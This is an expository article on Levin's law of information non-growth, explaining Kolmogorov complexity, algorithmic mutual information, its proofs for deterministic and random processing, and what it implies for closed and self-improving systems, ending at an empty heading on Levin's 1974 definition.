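# Levin's law of information non-growth and what a system can learn without input

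## What it means for one object to carry information about another

Levin's law of information non-growth is a theorem of algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in a single object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Leonid Levin published the law in 1974. It states that, apart from a fixed amount and rare luck, a program that receives no outside input cannot increase the information its data carry about a separate object, however long it rearranges the data, searches through them or tosses coins over them. Levin (1984) wrote in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* that "Torturing an uninformed witness cannot give information about the crime!"

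Computation seems to produce knowledge even without new input. A pocket calculator has no sensors, yet it shows its owner square roots that the owner did not know. A chess program that plays only against itself gets better at chess. To say whether such machines have gained information, and about what, we need a definition of information that applies to two particular objects, such as a file and a fact, without statistics about how often such objects occur together.

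### The shortest program for an object

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits x, or K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a universal machine, chosen as the reference, print x and then stop. A universal machine is a computer that can run any program, including programs that imitate other computers. Alan Turing described the first one in 1936, and an ordinary laptop would be one if its memory never ran out. K applies to texts, pictures and measurements because people can encode them as bits.

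A program that prints a thousand zeros needs little more than the number 1,000 and an instruction to repeat. Grünwald and Vitányi (2004), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, give the length of a program for n zeros as log n + 2 log log n bits (logarithms to base 2), which is about 17 for a thousand zeros, plus a constant for the instruction. The first thousand binary digits of π look patternless, but they have a program about as short. For a thousand tosses of a fair coin, the shortest program is, with overwhelming probability, hardly shorter than the string itself, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. At most one in 1,024 of the 1,000-bit strings has a program of 990 bits or fewer.

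The choice of reference machine has only a limited effect on K. Grünwald and Vitányi explain why with two programming languages, LISP and Java. Anyone who has a short Java program for x can turn it into a LISP program by attaching a translator from Java to LISP. The translator's length is the same for every x, so the two measures of complexity differ by at most a fixed amount. An error term of this kind, which depends on the fixed machine or program and not on the data, is called an additive constant, and nearly every equation in the subject holds only up to one. K therefore means nothing for a single short string, since one can always pick a machine with that string built in, but the constant matters little for long strings.

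Programs must also be self-delimiting, which means that the machine reads a program bit by bit and can tell from the bits themselves where it ends, so no valid program is the beginning of a longer one. A simple way to make n bits of text self-delimiting is to put n ones and a zero in front, which roughly doubles the length. A more compact way is to use this method only for the number n, written in binary, and then give the text, which adds about 2 log n bits.

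If no program is a prefix of another, two programs can be joined without a separator. A short fixed instruction followed by a program for x and a program for y is then a program for the pair, so the complexity of the pair, K(x,y), is at most K(x) + K(y) plus a constant. Early versions of the theory did not require programs to have this property, and many relationships held only with an error as large as the logarithm of the complexity. Levin pointed out in 1984 that such an error is negligible compared with the complexity but can exceed the mutual information, which is a difference between large numbers and may be small.

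Self-delimiting programs also turn lengths into probabilities. If the reference machine is fed coin tosses instead of a program, the chance that the tosses spell out the shortest program for x is 2^(−K(x)). This number is the universal probability of x, written m(x). Summed over all strings, the values of m come to at most 1. For a thousand zeros, m is one in a hundred thousand, up to a constant factor, and for a typical string of a thousand coin tosses it is no more than about 2^(−1000). The probability is called "universal" because of a theorem that compares m with any probability distribution a program can compute. m gives every string at least as much probability as that distribution does, up to a factor that depends on the distribution and not on the string. Grünwald and Vitányi call m a rigorous form of Occam's razor, since it gives more probability to strings with shorter descriptions.

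### The halting problem

No program can compute K for every string. Running all the shorter candidates and checking their output is not a reliable way to find the shortest program for x, because some candidates run forever, and watching them can't distinguish a program that will never stop from one that is slow. Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide for any given program whether it eventually stops.

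The halting sequence is an infinite sequence with one bit for each program, in order, which is 1 if the program stops and 0 if it does not. Every bit has a definite value, but no program can print the sequence. It is a natural target for the law, meaning an object about which someone seeks information. For example, *Randomness Conservation over Algorithms* (2013) bases its proofs on the amount of information a string carries about the halting sequence.

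The halting sequence is more redundant than it looks. Anyone who knows which halting k-bit program runs longest can run all the k-bit programs in parallel until that one stops, and conclude that the rest will never halt. Levin, in *Forbidden Information*, credits this observation to Barzdin. Specifying the slowest program takes k bits, so 100 bits are enough to determine which 100-bit programs halt, even though there may be as many as 10^30 of them. However, working out the answers from those 100 bits would take longer than any physical computer could run.

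### The bits that two objects share

The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. If y is a copy of x, the program only has to print its input, so K(x|y) is a small constant. If y is unrelated to x, it does not help, and K(x|y) is close to K(x).

Algorithmic mutual information measures how much one object helps with another:

I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y).

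The information that x carries about y is the number of bits saved by describing x and y together instead of separately. Up to a constant, it equals K(x) − K(x|y*), where K(x) is the length of the shortest program for x, and y* is the shortest program for y. Using y* instead of y matters because a program can compute both y and K(y) from y*, but no program can compute K(y) from y in general. The measure is symmetric, so x carries as much information about y as y does about x.

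Let B, P and Q be the results of 300, 700 and 700 separate coin tosses. Let x be B followed by P, and let y be B followed by Q. Each is a random string of 1,000 bits, so K(x) and K(y) are both about 1,000. A program that prints both strings has to contain B only once, along with P and Q, so K(x,y) is about 1,700. Describing the strings together therefore saves about 1,000 + 1,000 − 1,700 = 300 bits, the length of B. Someone who has x needs about 700 more bits to write down y. The table lists this pair with others, and its figures leave out additive constants and the few bits that state the lengths.

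| Pair of 1,000-bit strings | K(x) | K(y) | K(x,y) | I(x:y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, with a common block of 300 bits | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,700 | 300 |
| Random, from separate coin tosses | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| The same random string twice | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A thousand zeros twice | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 |

(With strings this short the constants could swamp some of the entries. Make every random block a thousand times longer and the constants stay as they were.)

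Mutual information differs from resemblance. Two strings from separate coin tosses agree in about 500 places but share no information. Two rows of zeros agree everywhere, yet they share only the few bits needed to describe a row of zeros. Conversely, flipping every bit of y in the first pair turns its copy of B into the exact opposite of B, but I(x:y) is still about 300 because a short instruction undoes the flip.

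Kolmogorov used a map as an example of one object carrying information about another, in a passage that Grünwald and Vitányi quote. A map contains a good deal of information about a region of the earth's surface, but most of the bits in a physical map describe the fine structure of its paper and ink, which is unrelated to the fine structure of the ground.

I(x:y) is also the length, up to logarithmic precision, of the longest secret key that two parties, one holding x and the other y, can establish over a channel anyone can overhear. Romashchenko and Zimand (2019) showed this in *An operational characterization of mutual information in algorithmic information theory* for parties who also know the complexities of x, y and the pair, and who may make random choices. For the strings in the example, the key is about 300 bits long.

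### Information as evidence against independence

Mutual information can also be read as a measure of dependence, and Levin's 1984 paper gives this reading equal weight. Suppose x and y arose independently, each drawn from the universal distribution m. The probability of the pair would be m(x) times m(y), or 2^(−K(x)−K(y)). The universal distribution on pairs, which allows for any kind of link between the two, gives the pair a probability of 2^(−K(x,y)). Dividing the second probability by the first gives 2^(I(x:y)), so I(x:y) is the logarithm of the factor by which the pair is likelier under some common origin than under independent ones. Levin calls it the "deficiency of independence". For the two strings with the common block, the factor is 2^300, about 2 × 10^90, which is far too large for anyone to believe that they came from separate coins.

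An examiner who suspects copying reasons in much the same way. If two students both write that 2 + 2 = 4, their agreement is not evidence of copying, because the answer is simple enough for each to have reached alone. If they make the same forty unusual mistakes in the same order, that suggests copying. Agreement counts as evidence only to the extent that what the two have in common is complex, meaning hard to describe.

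Levin draws x and y from m rather than from a more ordinary distribution because every object looks typical under m. Under another distribution, a pair might look improbable merely because x is peculiar by itself, which is not evidence of a link between x and y. A pair cannot fail an independence test built on m because of x alone or y alone, so a large value has to come from the relation between them. Read this way, the non-growth law means that if x came about with no connection to y, nothing anyone does to x alone will make it look connected.

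### From Kolmogorov's definition to Levin's law

Kolmogorov defined complexity and a first version of mutual information in 1965. Ray Solomonoff had reached a similar idea of complexity a few years earlier, and Gregory Chaitin arrived at it independently. Kolmogorov measured information as K(x) − K(x|y), with programs that were not yet self-delimiting. This measure was not symmetric, although he and Levin showed in 1967 that the asymmetry is at most logarithmic. It also violated the law, since according to Levin it can increase even when the processing only cuts off half the data. In *Laws of Information Conservation (Nongrowth)* (1974), Levin gave a new definition and announced that the quantity does not grow under random and certain other processes. The paper covered both finite strings and infinite sequences, but stated the infinite case without proof. Nobody published a proof of the probabilistic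 half of that case until Vereshchagin did in *Proofs of conservation inequalities for Levin's notion of mutual information of 1974* (2019). The 1984 paper with the uninformed witness proved the law for finite objects in about a page and built a wider theory of independence on it.

### Closed systems

The machine in the opening question, which receives nothing from outside, is a closed system, meaning that its later states depend only on its initial code and data and on random bits that are independent of the target. This definition rules out sensors, network connections and messages from users whenever they depend on the target. It also rules out a person who looks at each of the system's guesses and replies "warmer" or "colder", because each reply depends on the target and brings in up to one bit. An automatic test that accepts some answers and rejects others also brings in up to one bit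 per result if its author used the target to write it or if it uses data from the outside world. Any such test is an external check and counts as input. Random bits can also depend on the target, for example when the generator draws on thermal noise and the target is the temperature of the room.

A closed system can start with a library in its memory, since the law limits only what the system can add. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), a paper on self-improvement in AI, states that a fixed computation cannot make information about an external mechanism out of nothing. The computation has to be fixed because the law's additive constant depends on the program. If a programmer who has seen the target writes it into the code, the constant grows to cover what the programmer put there. This is why the definition counts initial code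 together with initial data.

The calculator and the chess program both obey the law. The rules of chess fit into a short program, and a slightly longer one could, given enough time, search the game to its end and print the best move in every position. The complete table of best moves is enormous, but its complexity is low because a short program can generate it. No object can carry more information about a target than the target's own complexity, up to a constant. The chess program held practically all of the information about the table before its first game, but it lacked the moves themselves, which take a great deal of computation to find. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, Levin's short overview of the field, makes the same distinction between having full information about an object and being able to construct it with reasonable effort.

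## Why a deterministic program cannot add information about a target

Let x be the data that a program A starts from, A(x) the string it prints, and y the target. For programs that use no random bits, Levin's theorem takes a simple form, which Vereshchagin states for all strings x and y such that A halts on x:

I(A(x):y) ≤ I(x:y) + c.

The additive constant c depends only on A, so the same c has to serve for a file of a kilobyte and a file of a terabyte, and for every target anyone might name. (Programs that never halt but go on printing need a theorem of their own.)

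The theorem rules out a gain in information about the target but allows a loss. In the earlier example, two strings of 1,000 bits, x and y, share a random block B of 300 bits, and x is B followed by P. A program that deletes P from x leaves a string that still carries 300 bits of information about y, while a program that deletes B leaves one that carries none.

A short argument nearly proves that running a program A on x cannot add more than a constant amount of information about a target y. Anyone who has x can run A to get A(x). If a 50-bit program prints y when given A(x), then A joined to that program prints y when given x, so K(y|x) ≤ K(y|A(x)) + c. But the information in x about y is K(y) − K(y|x*), where x* is the shortest program for x, and the information in A(x) about y is likewise defined using the shortest program for A(x). Someone who has x* can compute A(x), but in general cannot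 compute the shortest program for A(x). That program might therefore provide information about y that x* does not. A proof has to show that this extra information is at most a constant.

### Levin's proof

Levin proved the theorem in 1984 in four steps. The equations below hold up to additive constants.

The proof begins with a lemma by the mathematician Péter Gács:

K(x,K(x)) = K(x).

A string x together with the number K(x) is no more complex than x alone, because we can compute both from x*, which prints x and has length K(x).

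The next step is a chain rule, which splits the complexity of a pair:

K(x,y) = K(x) + K(y|x*).

One half of it is easy. The string x*, followed by the shortest program that turns x* into y, describes the pair, so the left side is at most the right side. For the other half, we need to specify y in only K(x,y) − K(x) bits to someone who already has x*. If we feed coin tosses to the reference machine, the chance that it prints some pair beginning with x is about 2^(−K(x)), since a short addition turns any program for such a pair into a program for x alone. The chance that it prints the pair (x,y) is about 2^(−K(x,y)). The pair (x,y) therefore has a share of about 2^(−(K(x,y)−K(x))) among the pairs that begin with x. An efficient code gives an item with a share of 2^(−k) a codeword of about k bits, much as Morse code gives common letters short signals, so y gets a codeword of about K(x,y) −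 K(x) bits. To rebuild this code, the receiver has to know x and K(x), which sets the scale for the shares, and x* supplies both.

Levin then shows that adding a string z to the data never lowers the information about y. One way to describe x, y and z together is to give x*, then a program that finds y from x*, then one that finds z from x*:

K(x,y,z) ≤ K(x) + K(y|x*) + K(z|x*).

By the chain rule, the right side equals K(x,y) + K(x,z) − K(x). The information that x and z jointly carry about y is K(x,z) + K(y) − K(x,y,z), and putting the bound into this expression gives

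I((x,z):y) ≥ K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y) = I(x:y).

The theorem follows when A(x) is the data and x is the string added to it. Then I(A(x):y) is at most the information about y in the pair (A(x),x). That pair holds nothing beyond x, because a program that runs A and copies x produces the pair from x, and deleting the first half of the pair gives x back. Replacing the pair with x therefore changes each complexity in the definition by at most a constant that depends on A, so I(A(x):y) ≤ I(x:y) + c. The proof in effect treats the output of every computation as what remains of the pair after x is discarded, which adds no information.

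### Why Kolmogorov's first definition broke the law

Kolmogorov's 1965 expression, K(x) − K(x|y), conditions on y, while Levin's conditions on y*. Because of this small difference, Kolmogorov's measure can rise even when, for example, a program only cuts off half of its input.

The trouble comes from the number K(u), which no program can compute from u. Let u be a string of n bits, and let the data be u followed by K(u), padded with leading zeros to n bits. Let the target be u itself. By Gács's lemma, the complexity of the data is K(u). Someone who has u needs K(K(u)|u) more bits to write down the data, so the 1965 expression gives K(u) − K(K(u)|u). Cutting off the second half of the data leaves u, for which the expression gives K(u) − K(u|u), which is K(u). The cut has therefore increased the data's supposed information about u by K(K(u)|u) bits.

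*Algorithmic Statistics*, by Gács, Tromp and Vitányi, reports a result of Gács that this increase can be as large as log n − log log n for some strings of n bits. For a string of a million bits, that is about 16 bits. The increase is small but grows without limit as the strings get longer, so no constant bounds it. Under Levin's definition, the data carry K(u) bits about u both before and after the cut.

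If we reverse the expression and define the information in x about y as K(y) − K(y|x), the quick argument above works, and processing the data cannot raise the measure. But dropping part of the target can now raise it. The string u would carry fewer bits about the pair (u,K(u)) than about u alone, although anyone who knows the pair knows u. Levin objects to the first definition for this reason in his 1984 paper.

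The newer definition also implies that every string x carries full information about its own complexity, so I(x:K(x)) equals K(K(x)), even when K(x) cannot be computed from x. Levin calls this unexpected in *Forbidden Information* and compares it to Occam's razor: for someone who starts with no information about x, obtaining x is as hard as obtaining its shortest description.

### The program's own code is part of the input

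The constant c still needs an explanation, since a large enough constant would make the theorem worthless. Gács, Tromp and Vitányi give a version in which its size is explicit. Let z be any string and q a program that computes z from x*. Then

I(z:y) ≤ I(x:y) + K(q),

up to a constant that depends only on the reference machine. Their proof rests on a triangle inequality, K(y|x*) ≤ K(y|z*) + K(z|x*), which means that describing y from x directly takes no more bits than going by way of z. The last term is at most K(q), and subtracting both sides from K(y) gives the result. If a second program g rewrites the target as well, the allowance grows by K(g). Restating a weight in pounds instead of kilograms therefore changes the information about it by a few bits at most.

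When the program q is large, the K(q) term may make the bound useless. Suppose q has 10,000 bits and cannot be compressed, and the target is a random string of 1,000 bits. No string carries more than about 1,000 bits of information about such a target, so a limit of I(x:y) + 10,000 excludes nothing. The limit has to allow all 1,000 bits, because q might contain the target and print it on a blank input.

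A useful bound has to count the code as part of the input, as the definition of a closed system does. Let U be a fixed universal machine that takes q and x together and prints what q makes of x. U is itself a deterministic program, so the theorem applies to it:

I(q(x):y) ≤ I((q,x):y) + c.

The constant c depends only on U, whatever program U runs. A 10,000-bit program written without any connection to the target leaves the bound practically unchanged. A commenter in *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self*, a LessWrong discussion, points out that an interpreter has constant complexity but can simulate programs of any complexity, because the extra complexity lies in the data that describe the simulated program.

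Information about a target has to be measured in the code and data together, because measuring each separately can miss some of it. Suppose the code q contains k, the result of 1,000 coin tosses, and the data x contain the target y with a bit flipped wherever k has a 1. The coin tosses in the code are unrelated to y. The data alone also look like coin tosses and carry no information about y. Together, the code and data determine y completely, because flipping the same bits back restores it. Cryptographers call this arrangement a one-time pad. The separate amounts of information add up to zero, while I((q,x):y) is about 1,000.

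Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove a bound that combines the two ways of accounting. They measure information relative to a background, which is everything the system can already look up, such as files on a disk. The information that a program's output carries about the target, beyond the background, is on average at most the smaller of the program's length and the information that the program itself carries about the target beyond that background. The bound is on the average because the theorem also covers random bits. For the unrelated 10,000-bit program, the smaller number is close to zero. For the one-time pad, with the flipped data in the background, the code that contains k correctly counts as carrying 1,000 bits.

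This result bears on whether a clever engineer could build a better predictor than Solomonoff induction, an idealized and uncomputable method that considers every possible program and gives more weight to shorter ones. A predictor's score is the probability it gave to what then happened, expressed in bits. A rival can beat Solomonoff induction by at most the number of bits of information that the rival's code holds about the data to be predicted, not counting information that Solomonoff induction can look up. The engineer can put what she knows into the code. But if physical processes are computable, her design work is also a computation, so it cannot add information about the data that neither she nor her sources had.

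### Programs that rewrite their own code

A self-improving program seems to avoid this limit because its code changes from round to round. If each new version came with its own constant, the constants would add up. At 100 bits a round, a million rounds would permit a gain of 100 million bits, and the theorem would place no useful limit on self-improvement. The system's method of improving itself can also change. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* treats whether an improvement to such a system also improves the operation that produces its successors as a central question.

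The constants do not add up if we treat code and data as one state. Call the initial state s₀. In each round, the fixed machine U runs the code in the current state, which prints the next state in full: new code, new data and, if it likes, a new procedure for making further changes. U itself never changes. The state after N rounds, s_N, therefore follows from s₀ and N, and a single short program can compute it by simulating U for N rounds. Only the number N in that program varies from one case to another. By the inequality of Gács and colleagues,

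I(s_N:y) ≤ I(s₀:y) + K(N) + c,

with one c for the whole run. *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* (2023) extends Levin's result in a similar direction for physical systems, to dynamics that vary and to long stretches of time, and obtains from it a general form of the second law of thermodynamics.

The allowance K(N) is small. In the compact self-delimiting code, a number near a million takes 20 bits for its binary digits and about 10 to mark where they end. Going from a million rounds to a billion adds about 11 bits. Even 10^100 rounds, more than any physical computer will complete, would allow about 350 bits. Many round numbers need fewer bits because a short program can print them.

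The same logarithm appears in an earlier result about self-improvement. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) describes a formal model by Mahoney, in which each program prints its successor and each successor is better at reaching a given goal within a time limit. Mahoney proved that the complexity of the nth program is at most of the order of log n. The 2015 paper infers that very little gain in knowledge would be possible in practice. That inference holds if knowledge means bits that the first program lacked, but not if it means speed, since a successor may do the same work far faster, as the LessWrong commenter observes. Levin's inequality also implies, as a limit on complexity does not, that if the first program has a million bits, none of them about the target, its successors can't convert those bits into information about the target.

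The bound includes an allowance for N because an outsider who chooses when to stop the program can use that choice to pass information in. Suppose the program is a counter that goes up by one each round, and the target is a random 20-bit number. Someone who knows the target switches the machine off when the counter reaches it. The final state is then the target, and the gain is about 20 bits, nearly all that the bound permits. Those bits came from the person, whose decision to stop the machine was an external check. If the machine stops for a reason unrelated to the target, such as the electricity budget running out, N carries practically no information about the target and the gain is close to zero.

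If nothing stopped it, the counter would pass through every 20-bit number, including the right one. Ebtekar and colleagues make a similar point about the Library of Babel, Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library of all possible 410-page books. A short program can print the entire library, but directions to a particular book would be as complex as its text.

A stopping time can also carry information about mathematics. Consider Turing machines with two symbols and five internal states, started on an empty tape. Ebtekar and colleagues note that the slowest of these machines to halt takes 47,176,870 steps. Suppose a program simulates all the machines, one step of each per round, and marks those that have halted. If an outsider stops it after exactly 47,176,870 rounds, every unmarked machine will run forever, so the list settles the halting problem for trillions of machines. The number of rounds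 has only 26 binary digits. With six states the method is hopeless in practice, because one known machine takes vastly more steps to halt than there are atoms in the universe.

If the program's own state determines when it stops, the term K(N) disappears. The simulation can run until the state contains a signal to halt, so the final state depends on s₀ alone and the bound becomes I(s₀:y) + c, however many rounds that takes. The bound holds even if the initial code includes Barzdin's clock, the slowest of all the 100-bit programs that halt. The program can use the clock to list the others that halt, without an outsider choosing when to stop, and the list contains about 100 bits of information about the halting sequence. Whoever put the clock into the code had already supplied those 100 bits by picking it out from all the other 100-bit programs.

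## Why random choice and trial and error do not add it either

A program that tosses coins can print any string, including one its data carry no information about. If the target is a password of 20 random bits, 20 coin tosses will match it once in 1,048,576 attempts on average, and the program then gains 20 bits of information about it. So the bound for deterministic programs can't hold for every outcome of a randomized program. Levin's theorem for randomized processing limits the probability of such gains.

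### The average over all random strings

Let x again be the data and y the target. The system produces a random string z, with probability P(z), by a process that does not depend on y, and then holds the pair (x,z). In his 1984 paper, Levin proved that

Σ P(z) · 2^(I((x,z):y)) ≤ C · 2^(I(x:y)),

where the sum runs over all strings z. The left side is the average of 2^(I((x,z):y)), and the factor C does not depend on x or y. It does depend on the procedure that generates z. Epstein (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Information Between Probabilities*, shows that C is at most about 2 to the power of that procedure's complexity. A random generator with the target built into it would therefore have a C large enough to allow for the target, just as a deterministic program's constant allows for its code. In Vereshchagin's version the probabilities may depend on x, so the system can use its data to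 decide which guesses to favour. Whatever it then computes from x and z falls under the deterministic theorem.

The proof takes a few lines if we write it in terms of the universal probability m, for which

2^(I(x:y)) = m(x,y) / (m(x) m(y)),

and, with z added to the data,

2^(I((x,z):y)) = m(x,y,z) / (m(x,z) m(y)).

If we put these into the inequality and multiply both sides by m(x) m(y), it remains to show that

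Σ P(z) m(x) m(x,y,z) / m(x,z) ≤ C · m(x,y).

Up to a constant factor, m(z) is at least P(z) for every string z, so we can replace P(z) with m(z). The product m(z) m(x) is at most a constant times m(x,z), because a program for z joined to a program for x prints the pair. This cancels the denominator and leaves the sum of m(x,y,z) over all z. A short addition turns any program that prints x, y and z into one that prints only x and y, so the sum is at most a constant times m(x,y). Because this bound covers all strings z together, only a few of them can have a strong link to the target.

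Levin averages 2^I rather than I, and he remarks that this makes the theorem stronger. The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, so his inequality implies that the average of I((x,z):y) is at most I(x:y) + log C, but this bound does not imply his inequality. For example, a machine could gain 1,000 bits about a secret in one run out of a thousand and nothing in the others. Its average gain is one bit, which could be within the additive constant. But in the average of 2^I, the one successful run contributes 2^1000 divided by 1,000, or about 10^298, so Levin's inequality rules the machine out unless its generator already contains most of the secret.

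### How unlikely a large gain is

By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative and averages at most C is t or more with probability at most C/t, since otherwise those cases alone would push the average above C. Here the quantity is 2 to the power of the gain, I((x,z):y) − I(x:y), so a gain of d bits or more has probability at most C · 2^(−d). Gács and colleagues derive the same bound for the output of any randomized computation.

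Ignoring the constant factor, the chance of gaining 20 bits is about one in a million, the chance of gaining 40 bits is about one in a trillion, and each further bit halves the chance. The 20 coin tosses that spelled out the password already did about as well as the bound permits, so no other way of using randomness can beat blind guessing by more than the constant factor.

The same limit applies to partial success. If a guess at a 1,000-bit target matches it in 600 places instead of the usual 500 or so, the guess carries roughly 30 bits of information about the target, because listing the guess's 400 errors takes about 30 bits less than writing out the target itself. The chance that a thousand coin tosses match a given string in 600 places or more is about one in seven billion, or 2^(−33).

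When a system tosses coins in every round, the limit on what it can gain by luck does not rise by a fixed amount each time, for the same reason that the constants do not add up when a program rewrites itself. The chance that the system's state after N rounds has gained more than K(N) + d bits is at most about 2^(−d), whether N is ten or a billion.

### Gains in information as scores on a test

Vereshchagin also states the theorem in the language of statistical tests. A test gives each random outcome z a score t(z), which is a whole number, and high scores have to be rare. The test is "expectation-bounded" if the average of 2^(t(z)) is at most 1, and "probability-bounded" if, for every n, a score of n or more has probability at most 2^(−n). In these terms, Levin's inequality means that

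I((x,z):y) ≤ I(x:y) + t(z) + c

for some expectation-bounded test t. Any gain beyond the constant is a score on this test.

An expectation-bounded test is like a bet on which the gambler at best breaks even on average. The gambler stakes one dollar and receives 2^t dollars, where t is the test's score, so a score of 20 pays about a million. By Markov's inequality, every expectation-bounded test is also probability-bounded, but the converse fails. For example, a bet that pays 2^n dollars with probability 2^(−n−1), for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, satisfies the 2^(−d) bound on probabilities. But each n adds half a dollar to the average payout, which is therefore infinite, so Levin's inequality excludes the bet.

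The hypothesis under test is that the system's random bits have nothing to do with the target. If a supposedly closed system has gained 40 bits about a password, the sensible conclusion is that it had help. The score depends only on x, y and the program, all fixed before the coins are tossed, so a critic can use it afterwards without seeming to have fitted the test to the result. Levin complains in the 1984 paper that classical probability theory lacks this advantage. If people notice only after the event that a lottery director's son has won the main prize ten years in a row, the theory gives no rigorous ground for doubting the director's honesty, because every particular sequence of winners was improbable. The mutual information between the son's tickets and the winning numbers measures their dependence, and nobody had to choose that measure after the draw.

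### A million guesses and a library of all books

Suppose 1,048,576 copies of a program each guess a 20-bit password at random. Each copy has about a one-in-a-million chance of being right, but the chance that at least one is right is about 63 percent. If the copies instead divide the possible passwords among themselves, one of them is certain to be right.

But the copies together hold only a list of all the 20-bit numbers. A very short program can print that list, so the list carries practically no information about the password. To use it, someone has to know which copy is right, and picking one item out of about a million takes 20 bits that nothing in the system supplies. An observer who already knows the password can find the successful copy, which holds 20 bits of information about it, but only by using the password. Grünwald and Vitányi report that Levin himself uses the word "password"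 for an unguessable infinite sequence that is an obstacle to completing axioms at random.

A list that contains a password is useful only to someone who can try the entries. *Distributed Storage for Data Security* (2014), which studies how to store hints about a password in separate places, measures a user's uncertainty in two ways. One is the number of guesses the user needs, which is the natural measure if he can check each guess by trying to open the account. The other is the length of a list that is sure to contain the password, which requires no checking.

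A program that prints the whole Library of Babel has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Each book in Borges's story has 410 pages of 40 lines, with about 80 characters to a line and an alphabet of 25 symbols, so a shelf number that can pick out any one book needs about 6.1 million bits. A book in ordinary English has a shorter address, but only because English is regular enough to compress, and the compressed text would work equally well as the address. Ebtekar and colleagues mention an exception, a library designed to privilege certain books, for instance by placing *Hamlet* on an altar. That copy is easy to find because a librarian who knew the play put it there.

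### What each pass or fail delivers

If a single program tries the numbers one after another on the lock that the password opens, it will succeed after at most 1,048,576 attempts. The lock opening shows which number is the password, so the program gains 20 bits. However, the lock's response depends on the password, so the lock is an external check and the system is no longer closed.

Research on password guessing models the check explicitly. *Measuring Information Leakage in Non-stochastic Brute-Force Guessing* (2021) assumes that the attacker has access to an oracle, a device that answers whether a guess equals the secret. The paper also measures information by how many candidates an observation eliminates. An observation that leaves 32,768 of the 1,048,576 numbers cuts the attacker's remaining candidates by a factor of 32, so he gains 5 bits.

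The information in the lock's answers can be counted in the same way. If all the numbers are equally likely, the first refusal rules out one candidate in a million and provides about 0.0000014 bits. If the first attempt succeeds, that one answer provides all 20 bits. If the lock opens just after the program has tried half the numbers, the refusals have provided one bit in total, because they halved the number of candidates, and the success provides the other 19. The total is 20 bits however the search goes.

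A yes-or-no answer delivers one bit on average if both answers are equally likely, and less otherwise. The two answers to "Is the number in the upper half?" are equally likely, and 20 such questions are enough to find the password. An attempt at the lock almost always fails, so it delivers only about 0.00002 bits on average. The inequality of Gács and colleagues gives the corresponding limit without any assumption about probabilities. If r is the record of the answers, adding r to the data x raises the information about y by at most K(r|x*), up to a constant. A record of half a million refusals followed by one success is long, but about 20 bits are enough to describe it, since the number of refusals determines the rest.

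A check gives information only about what it tests. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. Each creature carries a fixed rule that assigns one of 19 outputs to each of 19 inputs, and the initial population contains all such rules in equal numbers. Every day the environment presents one input, and only the creatures that give the correct output survive. After three days, all the survivors have the right output for the three inputs that have come up. On the fourth day, a new input kills 18 out of 19 of them, the same fraction as on the first day. If the correct rule was chosen at random, it contains about 81 bits of information, and three days of selection have given the survivors about 13 of them. Similarly, if a statistician draws hypotheses at random until one passes a test, that hypothesis does no better than chance on cases outside the test.

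Survivors do better on new inputs if the initial population was biased towards some rules, including the correct one. Ebtekar and colleagues expect such a bias in nature, because molecules fall more easily into simple arrangements than complicated ones. The advantage on the fourth day then comes from both the initial population and the answers of the first three days.

### Checks that use only data already in the system

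Some searches check their candidates without consulting the target. For example, a computer can look for the prime factors of a large number by guessing factors and multiplying them. To check a guess, it needs only the large number, which it already has and which determines the factors.

A stored hash is a less obvious case. Many websites keep a scrambled version of each password, called a hash, so that they can recognize the password without storing it. The scrambling is meant to be a one-way function, which Levin's *One Way Functions and Pseudorandom Generators* describes as easy to compute but hard to invert. Suppose a closed system has in its memory the hash of a 20-bit password and the program that computes hashes. The system can hash every 20-bit number and compare the results with the stored hash. If only one number matches, the system has found the password without outside help.

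The deterministic theorem applies to this search because the whole procedure is one program that starts from the hash and prints the password. The hash must therefore have already contained the 20 bits. Whoever computed the hash from the password put them there, and the search only made them readable. The theorem does not cover how long the search takes. The 1984 paper describes a method for all searches in which a program can check the candidates. It tries them in an order that weighs the length of each candidate's description against the time needed to compute the candidate from it, and it is as fast as any other method up to a constant factor.

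A test thus counts as input if its answers come from outside the system. A list of exam solutions stored in the system's memory from the start is part of the initial data, and marking answers against it adds no information beyond what the list contains. If a teacher keeps the list instead, each reply is input, even if the teacher says only "right" or "wrong". The same distinction applies to the checkers that developers use to train language models.

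A hash that is too short to identify the password shows the limits on both computation and chance. Suppose the stored hash has only 8 bits. About 4,096 of the 20-bit numbers will match it. The system can list them all, but it cannot tell which one is the password, because the hash contains only 8 of the 20 bits it needs. If it picks a match at random, it has about a 1 in 4,096 chance of being right, which is the 2^(−12) that the theorem allows for gaining the other 12 bits.

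## Infinite sequences and processes that never announce a final answer

The theorems so far concern finite strings and programs that stop. But the halting sequence is infinite, and a system may run forever. Levin's law also holds for programs that never stop printing, if mutual information is defined suitably for infinite sequences. The law fails for a program that prints a finite string and never indicates that the string is complete.

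### Why comparing beginnings does not work

Vereshchagin points out that if we measure the information two infinite sequences share in the obvious way, by comparing their first n bits and letting n grow, the result is infinite for every pair, even two sequences of zeros. The first n bits of any sequence determine n, so the two beginnings share at least about K(n) bits whatever the sequences contain. This came to 17 bits for a thousand zeros in the earlier table, and K(n) exceeds any limit if n is large enough.

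Levin (2012) observes in *Enumerable Distributions, Randomness, Dependence* that the point where a sequence is cut is arbitrary and not part of the sequence, yet information about that point can far outweigh the information the sequences share. A longer beginning may carry less information about where it was cut. For example, a cut after 2^20 bits takes fewer bits to describe than most earlier cuts.

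Subtracting the number of bits needed to describe n would remove this fault but leave another. If we insert a zero before every bit of a sequence, its information stays the same, but its first n bits take up 2n places. There is no reason to compare only beginnings, or only beginnings of equal length.

### Levin's definition of 1974

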